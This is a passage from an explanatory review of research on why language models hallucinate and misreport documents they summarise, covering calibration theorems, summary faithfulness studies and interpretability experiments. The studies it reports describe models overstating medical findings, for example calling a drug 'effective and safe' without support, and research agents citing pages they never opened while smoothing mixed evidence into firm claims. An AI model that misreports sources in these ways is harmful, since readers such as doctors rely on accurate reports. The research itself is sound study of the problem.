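The theorem fits some everyday experience with these models. They rarely get a country's capital wrong, and capitals appear so often in training data that their singleton rate is close to zero. But the date of death of someone who was not famous may appear in only one obituary, and the details of a town meeting may appear in only one set of minutes.

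References to books and articles fit this explanation less well. Publishers and academics repeat them on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models are known for inventing references. The theorem gives a lower bound, which allows for additional errors, so this doesn't contradict it, but rare facts are only part of the explanation.

### An earlier theorem and an experimental test

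The link between hallucination and facts that appear once comes from Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They considered a model that writes without a prompt and is trained on documents that each contain at most one fact. They proved that its hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen exactly once (called "monofacts"), minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small.

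Kalai and Vempala's main example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A model that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful on a phone, but if it writes whole sentences like this by itself, nearly all of them will be false. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all such posts appear only once in the training data. A calibrated model would then make up about half of the ones it writes. The later paper adds prompts, abstention and the is-it-valid test, so it also covers errors that don't involve rare facts.

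In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2024 version. They mostly used bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it and are simple enough that they could train thousands. Each model learned from 10,000 film facts, each consisting of an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied how often facts were repeated and counted how many of the model's statements were false.

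As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A 50% rate when every fact was seen once is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

Miao and Kearns then made models worse calibrated on purpose. They repeated as little as 5% of the training examples so that the model put too much probability on facts it had learned well. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the method made a significant difference in six of the eight set-ups they tried. The result is surprising because developers normally remove duplicates from training data. The experiments used bigram models and transformers with some further training on short biographies, and it isn't clear that the method would work in pretraining a large model.

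### What changes after pretraining

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* covers only calibrated models, and Kalai and Vempala explicitly warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. A passage in the 2025 preprint is headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had pretraining alone. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to anything else.

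Post-training can make a model poorly calibrated, and the theorem then no longer applies to it. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model aligned with what users want should be poorly calibrated. "Calibrated" here means that the model produces each sort of text about as often as it appears in the training data. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it lacks an answer will say so much more often than people do in print, so it is poorly calibrated in this sense even if it isn't overconfident and judges its own uncertainty very well.

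In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The theorem allows for this but doesn't show how to do it. A model can also become less calibrated by settling on one wrong date, as the table of imaginary models illustrates. A developer could get a similar effect by setting the software to always pick the most probable token. The model would then give the same answer on each attempt, but if it had no information about the birthday, that answer would still be wrong.

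Real text is also messier than the text in the theorems, since many facts follow a partial pattern, like the lunches of someone who usually eats in the same place. Kalai and Vempala accept that such patterns could lower the minimum rate of hallucination. The 18% for birthdays applies to an idealised model at a stage of training that most users never see, so it shouldn't be treated as a forecast for ChatGPT or any other product.

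### Do the theorems apply to summaries?

The birthday argument is about facts that a model has to recall, whereas a summary should take its facts from the prompt. Kalai and Vempala treat errors about a supplied document as a separate problem. They see no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur, because a program that could check each summary against the document could discard the ones that fail. They add that a prompt containing the facts can make hallucination unnecessary. They also cite OpenAI's report that it reduced GPT-4's errors about supplied documents more than its other hallucinations.

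Neither paper proves a theorem specifically about summaries, so applying their results to summaries is an inference. In the invented drug trial example, the faulty summary placed the trial at Northfield General Hospital. The report names no hospital, so the model must have drawn on its weights to produce the name. The location of a small trial is close to an arbitrary fact, and it may appear in the training data once or not at all. Theorem 3 therefore gives good reason to expect the name to be wrong.

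The theorem doesn't explain why the model names a hospital at all. If the summaries in its training data seldom added outside details, a calibrated model would seldom add them either. The theorem also covers only factual errors, so it doesn't apply to a true but unfaithful addition, such as the drug's launch date of 2019.

Theorem 3 doesn't apply to the summary that changed 12% to 21%, because the correct figure was in the prompt and the model wasn't missing any knowledge. Theorem 2 does apply, because $E$ can be any set of errors, including every plausible summary that the source doesn't support. If a calibrated model's probabilities fail to separate faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, the model will write unfaithful ones. The most relevant cause of that failure in the paper is what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model.

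Their simplest example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model might have to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". The first word of each sentence determines the right answer, but the model can use only "out of". It therefore treats the two sentences identically and gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it learns from.

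More generally, let $\text{opt}$ be the lowest misclassification rate that a given model design could reach across all weights and thresholds. Replacing $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ with $\text{opt}$ in Theorem 2 gives a minimum error rate for that design.

Modern models can use the whole prompt but can still make mistakes about what it contains. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word as four tokens, "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out and reliably counts correctly. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, their results differ because of how well each model suits the task. A misread figure in a summary could be the same kind of error.

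Theorem 2 is hard to turn into an actual error rate for summaries. Neither paper measures how well a model's probabilities separate faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. The theorem's ratio can also mix counts from different documents. A long report might have millions of faithful summaries, while a short memo in the same collection has only a few thousand plausible unfaithful ones. Dividing the millions by the thousands would make the lower bound vanish. Applying the theorem to one document at a time avoids this, since most documents have far more unfaithful summaries than faithful ones.

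The statistics of rare facts don't explain why a model would make mistakes when summarizing a four-sentence report. The 12% figure takes up only a few tokens of the prompt, and those statistics give no reason why it should be hard to copy.

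## Why do models misreport a document they have been given?

Around 2020, researchers found a more direct cause of errors in summaries. Summarising programs were trained on large collections of articles paired with human-written summaries, and many of those summaries contained information that was not in the articles.

### Learning from unfaithful summaries

Maynez and colleagues studied programs trained on XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article's "summary" is the sentence the journalist wrote to introduce it. Readers saw that sentence first, so the rest of the article didn't have to repeat every name, date or job title in it.

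For 500 of the articles, they compared the journalist's sentence with summaries by four programs. Three annotators read each summary against its article and marked any words that the article didn't support. The table shows the percentage of summaries in which all three marked at least one word in common.

| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen, which can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
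| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S, the only one with pretraining | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists added unsupported details about as often as the programs did. A calibrated program that learned from documents paired with the journalists' summaries should therefore add such details often.

The journalists' additions were presumably true, although nobody checked. The programs learned to add information too, but without the knowledge the journalists had. Of BertS2S's summaries, 73.1% were unfaithful, and only 7.8% were both unfaithful and true. Maynez and colleagues also trained an early GPT model on the same data, but left it out of the annotation. Its summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, correctly added that the election was in 2016, a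 date the article doesn't give. The summary also misnamed him Zac Goldwin and wrongly described him as wanting to be Labour's candidate.

Bad training examples don't explain everything in the table. Between 17% and 20% of the programs' summaries misrepresented something in the article, compared with 7% of the journalists'. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on measuring faithfulness, found that programs trained on CNN/DailyMail, a news collection whose summaries mostly reuse the article's wording, were significantly more faithful than programs trained on XSum. But the errors they did make more often contradicted the article than added to it.

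A model can keep the writing style it learned in training when the task changes. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, gave older models 50 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. BART had been trained on CNN/DailyMail, and about 97% of the words in its summaries came from the article in both collections, though the figure for XSum's human-written summaries is only 61%. The measure counts shared words, so it shows how much a model copies but not whether its summaries are faithful.

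The XSum error rates are out of date. A chatbot learns to summarise from a huge variety of text and then from post-training, and a user can tell it to leave out anything the document doesn't contain. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models with human-written ones on five collections, which did not include XSum. For four of the five, the prompt forbade outside information. Crowd workers rated the human summaries higher for faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. The same workers found GPT's and Claude's summaries more coherent than the human ones. Some of the documents were extremely long, so the workers may not have checked them thoroughly.

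Earlier studies concluded that models hallucinate less than human writers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, because checking a summary only against the source counts a writer's accurate background detail as an error, just like a model's invented one. When they checked claims against outside evidence, human summaries did better on all four of their automatic measures. It is hard to tell whether unfaithful training examples still contribute to current models' errors, because developers rarely publish the summaries they use in post-training.

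### Shorter sentences can make broader claims

A summary has to leave words out, and a sentence usually reads well without its qualifiers. For example, "Pain scores fell by 12% among 120 adults who took the drug for eight weeks" can be shortened to "Pain scores fell by 12%" and then to "The drug reduces pain." Each shorter version is grammatical but claims more, because the missing words limited the claim.

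Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models overgeneralize a study's findings. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, mostly of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and looked for three kinds of broad conclusion. The first was a "generic", a statement about a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second was a result stated in the present tense, which no longer refers only to the people in the study. The third was a recommendation.

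Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, with a plain request for a summary and with the added instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

| Model | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

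Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are trivial. In one of their examples, an abstract says that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but still specified adults with obesity. Few readers would understand the result differently.

Some summary errors could affect a patient. A trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. Its summary omits the doses and the 26-week period, and adds a claim about safety that the abstract's conclusion doesn't make.

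Peters and Chin-Yee also had the models summarise 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions, while the experts' summaries were not. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is not the same as "nearly five times more likely", as people often report it. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, about 55% of the models' summaries would.

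The comparison is probably a little unfair to models in general. It included GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but not Claude, whose summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals. The human writers were also specialists writing for specialists, and a university press office might have done worse.

Still, the experts show that a writer can shorten a medical article without broadening its conclusions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources than the models' summaries, yet readers rated them more faithful. So shortening a text can introduce this error, but something else must make models more prone to it than people.

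Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that post-training may teach models to leave out qualifiers, because the people who rate responses may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. The training text may contribute too, since scientists often overgeneralise in their own articles. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated generic scientific statements higher than either laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. This preference could explain why models overgeneralise in summaries, but nobody has shown that it does.

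Surprisingly, the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9 across the models, with Claude the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they stress that they haven't tested the idea. A simpler explanation is that the prompt didn't mention scope. "The drug reduces pain" isn't obviously inaccurate, so a general instruction to avoid inaccuracies does little to make a model add "in 120 adults over eight weeks".

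The newest models in this study date from early 2025, and no one seems to have repeated it directly with 2026 models. The closest recent work is on reports that draw on many documents.

### Several documents at once

Models can make new kinds of errors when they summarise several documents together. Suppose a doctor gives a model three reports on a pain drug and asks what they say about its effects on sleep, which none of them mentions. A faithful answer would say that the reports don't cover sleep. But the request implies that there is something to summarise, and a model can easily produce a plausible paragraph about sleep.

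Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Single to Multi* with sets of news articles and conversations. When they asked for a summary of a topic that the documents didn't cover, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one about 79% of the time and GPT-4o 44% of the time. Both models are old now. GPT-4o's rate was still alarming, but the improvement suggests that this fault can be reduced.

The researchers also asked the models about topics that the documents did cover. Across the five models they tested, up to 75% of a summary's content was hallucinated on average. When people examined more than 700 of the models' points, they found most errors came from not following the instructions or being too generic, rather than from invention. For example, a summary that was supposed to cover sleep might include a true statement about the trial's funding, which is a poor answer but not a fabrication.

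Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measure a subtler problem they call "smoothing", in which a report turns mixed or limited evidence into a firm conclusion. They gave research questions to seven systems that search the web and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for evidence that supported the conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model then compared the conclusion with all this evidence and scored the mismatch from 1 (none) to 5.

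Singha Roy and colleagues regard conclusions that score 3 or more as materially misleading. On ResearcherBench, one of four sets of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 51% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. These rates may be too high, because in a validation test a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

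Smoothing increased when the question asked which of two approaches was more promising. The system would pick one and drop the qualifications that made the choice less clear. As with the missing topic, the question presupposed an answer that wasn't in the documents.

A more basic cause is that the systems often cited pages they hadn't opened in full. The smaller model GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and used search extracts for the rest, with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 fetched the full page for only 2% of the pages it cited. A 585-character extract will often contain a study's main finding but not its limitations.

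Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write their reports again with the full text of the cited documents in the prompt, with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or with both. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, as before | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
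| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

For both models, the combination removed more than half of the overstated conclusions, and neither change did nearly as much alone. This makes sense, because instructions to respect a study's limits are of little use if the model hasn't been given those limits. The result also suggests that Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt backfired because of its content, not because instructions in general don't work. But the two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so they don't settle the question.

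A quarter of Sonnet 5's conclusions still scored 3 or more when it was given the full documents and the instructions, so missing text was only part of the problem.

### The middle of the source and the end of the summary

A model may not use every part of a document equally well. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) reports that summaries were less faithful to material in the middle of a long input than to material at the beginning or end. This extends the earlier "lost in the middle" finding that models answering questions make less use of information in the middle of their input. If the drug trial report were 200 pages long and mentioned the two withdrawals on page 90, a summary would be more likely to omit or misstate them than if they were on the first page.

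The position of a sentence in the summary matters too. Belém and colleagues found more hallucinations towards the end of summaries. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied this pattern in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* by having four fairly small models summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The short summaries were 100 to 200 words long, and the long ones were up to 30% of the length of the source.

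The researchers split every sentence of a summary into separate facts and used a program to score how strongly the source supported each one. Then they divided the summary into fifths and averaged the scores within each fifth. The table gives the results for long summaries by two of the models.

| Model | Source length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
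| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 3,000 tokens | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

These are average support scores, so 0.61 doesn't mean 39% of the facts were false. Llama's scores fell towards the end of its summaries at every source length, including for scientific papers and government reports. Mistral's showed no steady decline. Short summaries by the other three models also got worse towards the end, by about the same amount whether the source was short or long. The length of the output seems to matter more here than the length of the input.

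Yang and colleagues tested two explanations for the decline. One was that summaries naturally put their best-supported material first and end with less important points, in which case human summaries should decline too. When they scored human-written summaries from CNN/DailyMail, the scores dipped in the middle but recovered at the end, while the scores for Llama's summaries of the same articles fell below 0.6.

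This doesn't quite rule out the explanation. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay close to the article's wording to the end, whereas a chatbot often finishes with a general conclusion that draws on several passages. The scoring program compares each fact with one part of the source at a time, so it could give such a conclusion a low score even when the whole document supports it. The scoring method might therefore account for some of the decline.

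The second explanation concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. As a summary grows, a model might draw more on its own text and less on the source. Yang and colleagues measured nearly four times as much attention in Llama for the final sentence of the summary as for the first or middle one, whereas the levels in Mistral were similar. They interpret this as a shift towards the model's own text, which would fit the difference between the two models' scores. But this is a correlation, and the two models differ in many other ways.

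Their attempts to fix the problem give mixed support to this account. When they split a 7,000-token source into pieces, had Llama summarise each piece and merged the results, the score for the last fifth of the summary rose from 0.64 to 0.75, as one would expect if the trouble came from writing a long text in one go. AdaCAD, a method meant to keep the output closer to the source as the model writes, raised the scores for the first four fifths but left the last at 0.64. If the model were simply relying less on the source as it wrote, the last fifth should have gained the most.

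The pattern may be weaker in current systems. In the 2026 reports that Singha Roy and colleagues examined, longer reports by the same system contained slightly more smoothing, with a correlation of only 0.12.

### Mistakes that carry forward

In a long output, an early mistake can also lead to more mistakes later, which researchers call snowballing. Suppose a report says that pain scores fell by 12%, or about an eighth, but the model has written "Pain scores fell by 21%, or about a". The natural next word is "fifth", which matches the wrong figure. The model may then call the effect "substantial" and conclude that the trial shows the drug's promise. One wrong token has made the summary wrong throughout, but the summary is consistent, so the error is harder for a reader to notice.

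Ordinary training gives a model little practice at recovering. Write $y^*$ for a human-written summary in the training data and $\hat y$ for one that the model writes itself. In training, the model learns to predict each token from the correct ones before it, by minimising

$$-\sum_{j} \log \pi(y^*_j \mid x, y^*_{<j}; \theta).$$

When a user asks for a summary, the model's own earlier tokens, $\hat y_{<j}$, take the place of $y^*_{<j}$.

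If the human summaries of the trial all say 12%, the model never has to continue a sentence that says 21% during training, but it may have to in use if it writes the wrong figure itself. This mismatch is known as exposure bias. The "12" also contributes only one term to the sum in the formula, like every other token, even though it may be the most important one in the summary.

In later stages of post-training, the model generates whole responses and learns from their scores. This reduces the mismatch because the model encounters its own mistakes during training. But a single score for a whole summary doesn't identify which token was wrong.

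Snowballing could explain the decline that Yang and colleagues found towards the end of long summaries, but the decline doesn't prove it. Mistral also builds each sentence on the ones before it, yet its summaries showed no steady decline. Models also don't always stay consistent with their own errors. The Copilot answer that named Francis as the current pope went on to give the date of his death. A better test would be to change one figure near the start of a summary, let the model continue, and count how many more errors follow than when the figure is right.

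The first mistake, which snowballing can't explain, may sometimes be bad luck. If "21" had a 2% chance and the software drew tokens at random, it would turn up in about one summary in 50, and generating the summary again would usually give the right figure. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) rely on this tendency in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, where they combine sentences from several summaries of one document. They observe that supported information often recurs across summaries, while unsupported claims are typically less stable.

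Always picking the most probable token would also exclude a "21" with a 2% chance. Setting the temperature to 0 does roughly this, and in Peters and Chin-Yee's study it cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7. But lowering the temperature won't help if the model has misread the report and "21" is its most probable token.

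## What happens inside the model when it invents something?

The network's calculations must have scored "21" above "12" to make it the most probable token. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, in which attention heads can copy a detail from the source into the output and feed-forward layers can supply one from parametric memory.

### Copying and remembering

Each layer of a transformer adds something to the list of numbers that represents a token. Write $x$ for the list at the latest token as it enters a layer. The layer then computes

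$$x' = x + \sum_h A_h, \qquad x'' = x' + F(x'),$$

where $A_h$ is the output of attention head $h$ and $F$ is the feed-forward layer. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

An attention head combines information from earlier tokens in proportion to the weight it gives each one, with the weights adding up to 1. In a copying head, a large weight on a token makes the same token more likely to come next. If the summary so far is "Pain scores fell by", such a head might put most of its weight on the "12" in the report, which raises the probability of "12".

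A feed-forward layer can't draw on other tokens directly. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the list and adds its own set of numbers:

$$F(x') = \sum_i m_i v_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is how strongly neuron $i$ responds and $v_i$ is what it adds. The model learns both during training. Researchers think these layers store much of the model's factual knowledge. After "'A Room of One's Own' was written by", some neurons might add numbers that favour "Woolf". After "In a trial at", others might favour the names of hospitals, even if the report doesn't name one.

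The two routes aren't fully separate, because the feed-forward layer works on a list that already includes whatever the heads copied. Still, researchers can study one component at a time. They can measure it during faithful and unfaithful outputs, which gives a correlation. They can also switch it off or amplify it and see what changes, which gives much better evidence about causes. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so most of these experiments use fairly small open models instead of the leading chatbots.

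### Switching off the copying heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that copy from long documents. They hid a sentence in a long stretch of unrelated text, recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. Then they asked the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. They scored each head by the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copied. A head counted as copying a token if, when the model wrote that token, the head put its largest weight on the same token in the hidden sentence.

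In every model the researchers tested, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. When they masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 at finding the sentence. Masking 50 random heads did much less harm. A model with some of its copying heads masked might mention the sandwich but leave out the park, and it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge when all of them were masked.

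They also masked the copying heads in Mistral 7B while it answered questions about recent news articles. Its scores fell by 9.2% and 23.1% in two versions of the test, while masking random heads made no significant difference. Short answers from memory barely changed. But the copying heads do more than prevent hallucinations. Masking them also made the model worse at problems it had to reason through in writing, because it has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

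This intervention shows that disabling these heads is enough to make a model invent things, but it doesn't show that most inventions happen this way. Wu and colleagues also have some evidence from unaltered models. When these models hallucinated an answer, the copying heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information.

The method is also less suited to summaries than to questions with an answer to copy, because an abstractive summary is mostly paraphrase. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score counts only exact copying, so it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase.

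### When memory outweighs the source

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tested in *ReDeEP* whether a model's output becomes unfaithful when it relies too little on the source and too much on its memory. They studied Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries with hallucinations marked by people, using two scores. The first estimates how much each attention head draws on the source, by comparing the model's internal representation of the token it is writing with those of the source tokens the head weights most heavily. The second estimates how much memory a feed-forward layer adds, by measuring how much the layer changes the probabilities for the next token.

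The correlations fit the theory. In hallucinated responses, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads had lower average source scores than in truthful ones, and the later feed-forward layers had higher memory scores. Sun and colleagues then combined the two scores into a detector. The table shows its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated response above a random truthful one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

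| Model | Source score alone | Memory score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Most of the detector's performance here comes from the source score, and the memory score adds only 0.01 to 0.02. In a second version of the detector, which compares longer passages instead of single tokens, the memory score adds as much as 0.10. Even with both scores, the detector ranks about a fifth to a quarter of the pairs wrongly, so much remains unexplained.

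The researchers intervened by replacing the attention of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplying the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful responses significantly more than the same changes to neighbouring components did. Multiplying a layer's output by ten is drastic, though, and like Wu and colleagues' masking, it shows how to make a working model fail.

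To attempt a repair, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers whenever the detector flagged a token. For Llama 2 on RAGTruth, they multiplied the heads' output by 5 and the layers' output by 0.2. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers more truthful "to a certain extent". It compared the answers only for truthfulness, so the comparison doesn't show whether they became clumsier or left more out.

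Later work disputes what the scores measure. *LUMINA* (2025) objects that nobody had checked whether they reflect real use of the source and memory, and that someone has to choose the heads and layers for each model. The choices vary widely. One version for Llama 2 7B used ten feed-forward layers, while one for Llama 3 8B used 30, nearly all of them. *FACTUM* (2026) adds that the source score covers the whole prompt, including the instructions, and that the method wrongly treats the two routes as independent.

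Models don't always rely on memory when it conflicts with the text. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares attention models with state-space models, which carry information forward through the text without attention. It tested fourteen models on 31-line texts containing a planted false fact. The attention models repeated the falsehood 91.1% of the time on average, and the state-space models 52.9%. Even when they had answered correctly without the text, attention models repeated it at least 93.5% of the time. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) alters the internal activity of three small models to shift them between copying from the text and recalling from memory. It reports in its title that copying is easier to induce.

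A faithful summary should repeat what its source says, even if it is false. These results therefore suggest that a transformer can easily keep to a short, explicit statement that conflicts with its memory. Summarizing may be harder when the source has no answer to copy, or when the model has to rephrase or combine several statements.

### Attending to the right sentence and still getting it wrong

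When Llama 2 7B misreported a document, it had usually attended to the right information and then lost or misused it. Sun and colleagues found the passage that received the most attention while the model was writing the hallucinated words, and asked GPT-4o whether that passage was enough to reveal the error. The answer was yes in 77.5% of cases.

Onyshchuk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing translation with summarisation. They studied 3,414 German-to-English translations by an older model. In the worst hallucinations, which had nothing to do with the German sentence, the model attended most to the same source token at almost every step. A score based on this pattern had an AUC of 0.957 for detecting these hallucinations, but 0.672 for translations that were partly supported by the source.

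On news summaries, a related attention score achieved only 57.4% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Guessing would give 50%, and a checker trained for the job reached 72.1%. Even the 57.4% is inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same summaries they used to test the score.

They explain the gap by distinguishing "retrieval failure", in which the model doesn't attend to the relevant text, from "content misuse", in which the model attends to it but misrepresents it. For example, a model could attend to "120 adults" and "12%" in the drug-trial report and still write "The drug reduces pain", a mistake that an attention score can't detect.

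The explanation is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The summaries came from other programs, and the researchers measured attention in T5, a small older model, as it processed them. T5's attention may not reveal why a different program made an error.

### Removing half the weights

If memory causes hallucinations, removing some of it might help. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*. Pruning sets a model's less important weights to zero so that it runs faster. They pruned half the weights in five models and used automatic measures to compare hallucination in the summaries before and after. The pruned models hallucinated significantly less by these measures in 284 of 300 comparisons.

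People also compared 100 pairs of news summaries for each of two models. The table shows how often they chose each version.

| Which summary... | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has more hallucinations? | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| omits more crucial information? | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| repeats itself more? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
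| is closer in meaning to the source? | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

Pruning clearly reduced hallucinations for Llama 2, but for Mistral the difference between 12 and 10 could easily be chance. Summaries from both pruned models had more omissions and repetition, and people found them less close to the source in meaning. Someone who cared only about invented statements would prefer the pruned Llama 2, but a doctor who needed to know about the two withdrawals might not.

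Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge and so forces the model to rely on the source, because summaries from heavily pruned models shared more wording with the source. But as they increased pruning of Llama 2 models from 10% to 30%, the hallucination measures fell even though the shared wording also fell, which doesn't entirely fit this explanation. Pruning also removes weights from all over the network, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of the feed-forward memory. And an automatic measure may simply give better scores to copied text.

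### The familiar-name circuit

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a more specific cause of invention in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They used circuit tracing, a method for finding patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts and tracking how one pattern strengthens or weakens another.

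*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a model that declined to answer by default. A pattern that responded to familiar names suppressed that default. If the pattern responds to a name that the model has encountered often but stored few facts about, it can switch off the refusal even though the model has no answer to give. The feed-forward layers will still favour some plausible continuation. The paper calls the resulting errors "misfires" of the circuit.

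To test the idea, the researchers asked the model about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, and it declined to answer. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, they then increased the signals for familiarity, and the model produced plausible but false details about him. This is better evidence than the masking experiments offer, because the researchers changed one specific signal and got the result their theory predicted.

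This account covers only selected examples in one model. According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, an online summary of the research, the tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts. That figure doesn't measure how many hallucinations the circuit causes, which remains unknown.

The account also concerns questions that a model can decline, but a request to summarise a document gives it little reason to decline. A familiar drug name in the trial report might still make the model more likely to add a launch date from memory, but this is speculation.

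### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for neurons associated with hallucination. They asked six open models general-knowledge questions, repeating each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. They measured each neuron's share of the feed-forward layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's internal activity. The training penalised the probe for every neuron it used, so the probe relied on only a few.

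Probes that used fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons correctly classified 70% to 84% of new answers to questions of the same kind, compared with 56% to 68% for probes that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented subjects, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, the probe's accuracy was 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B but only 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was worse than with random neurons.

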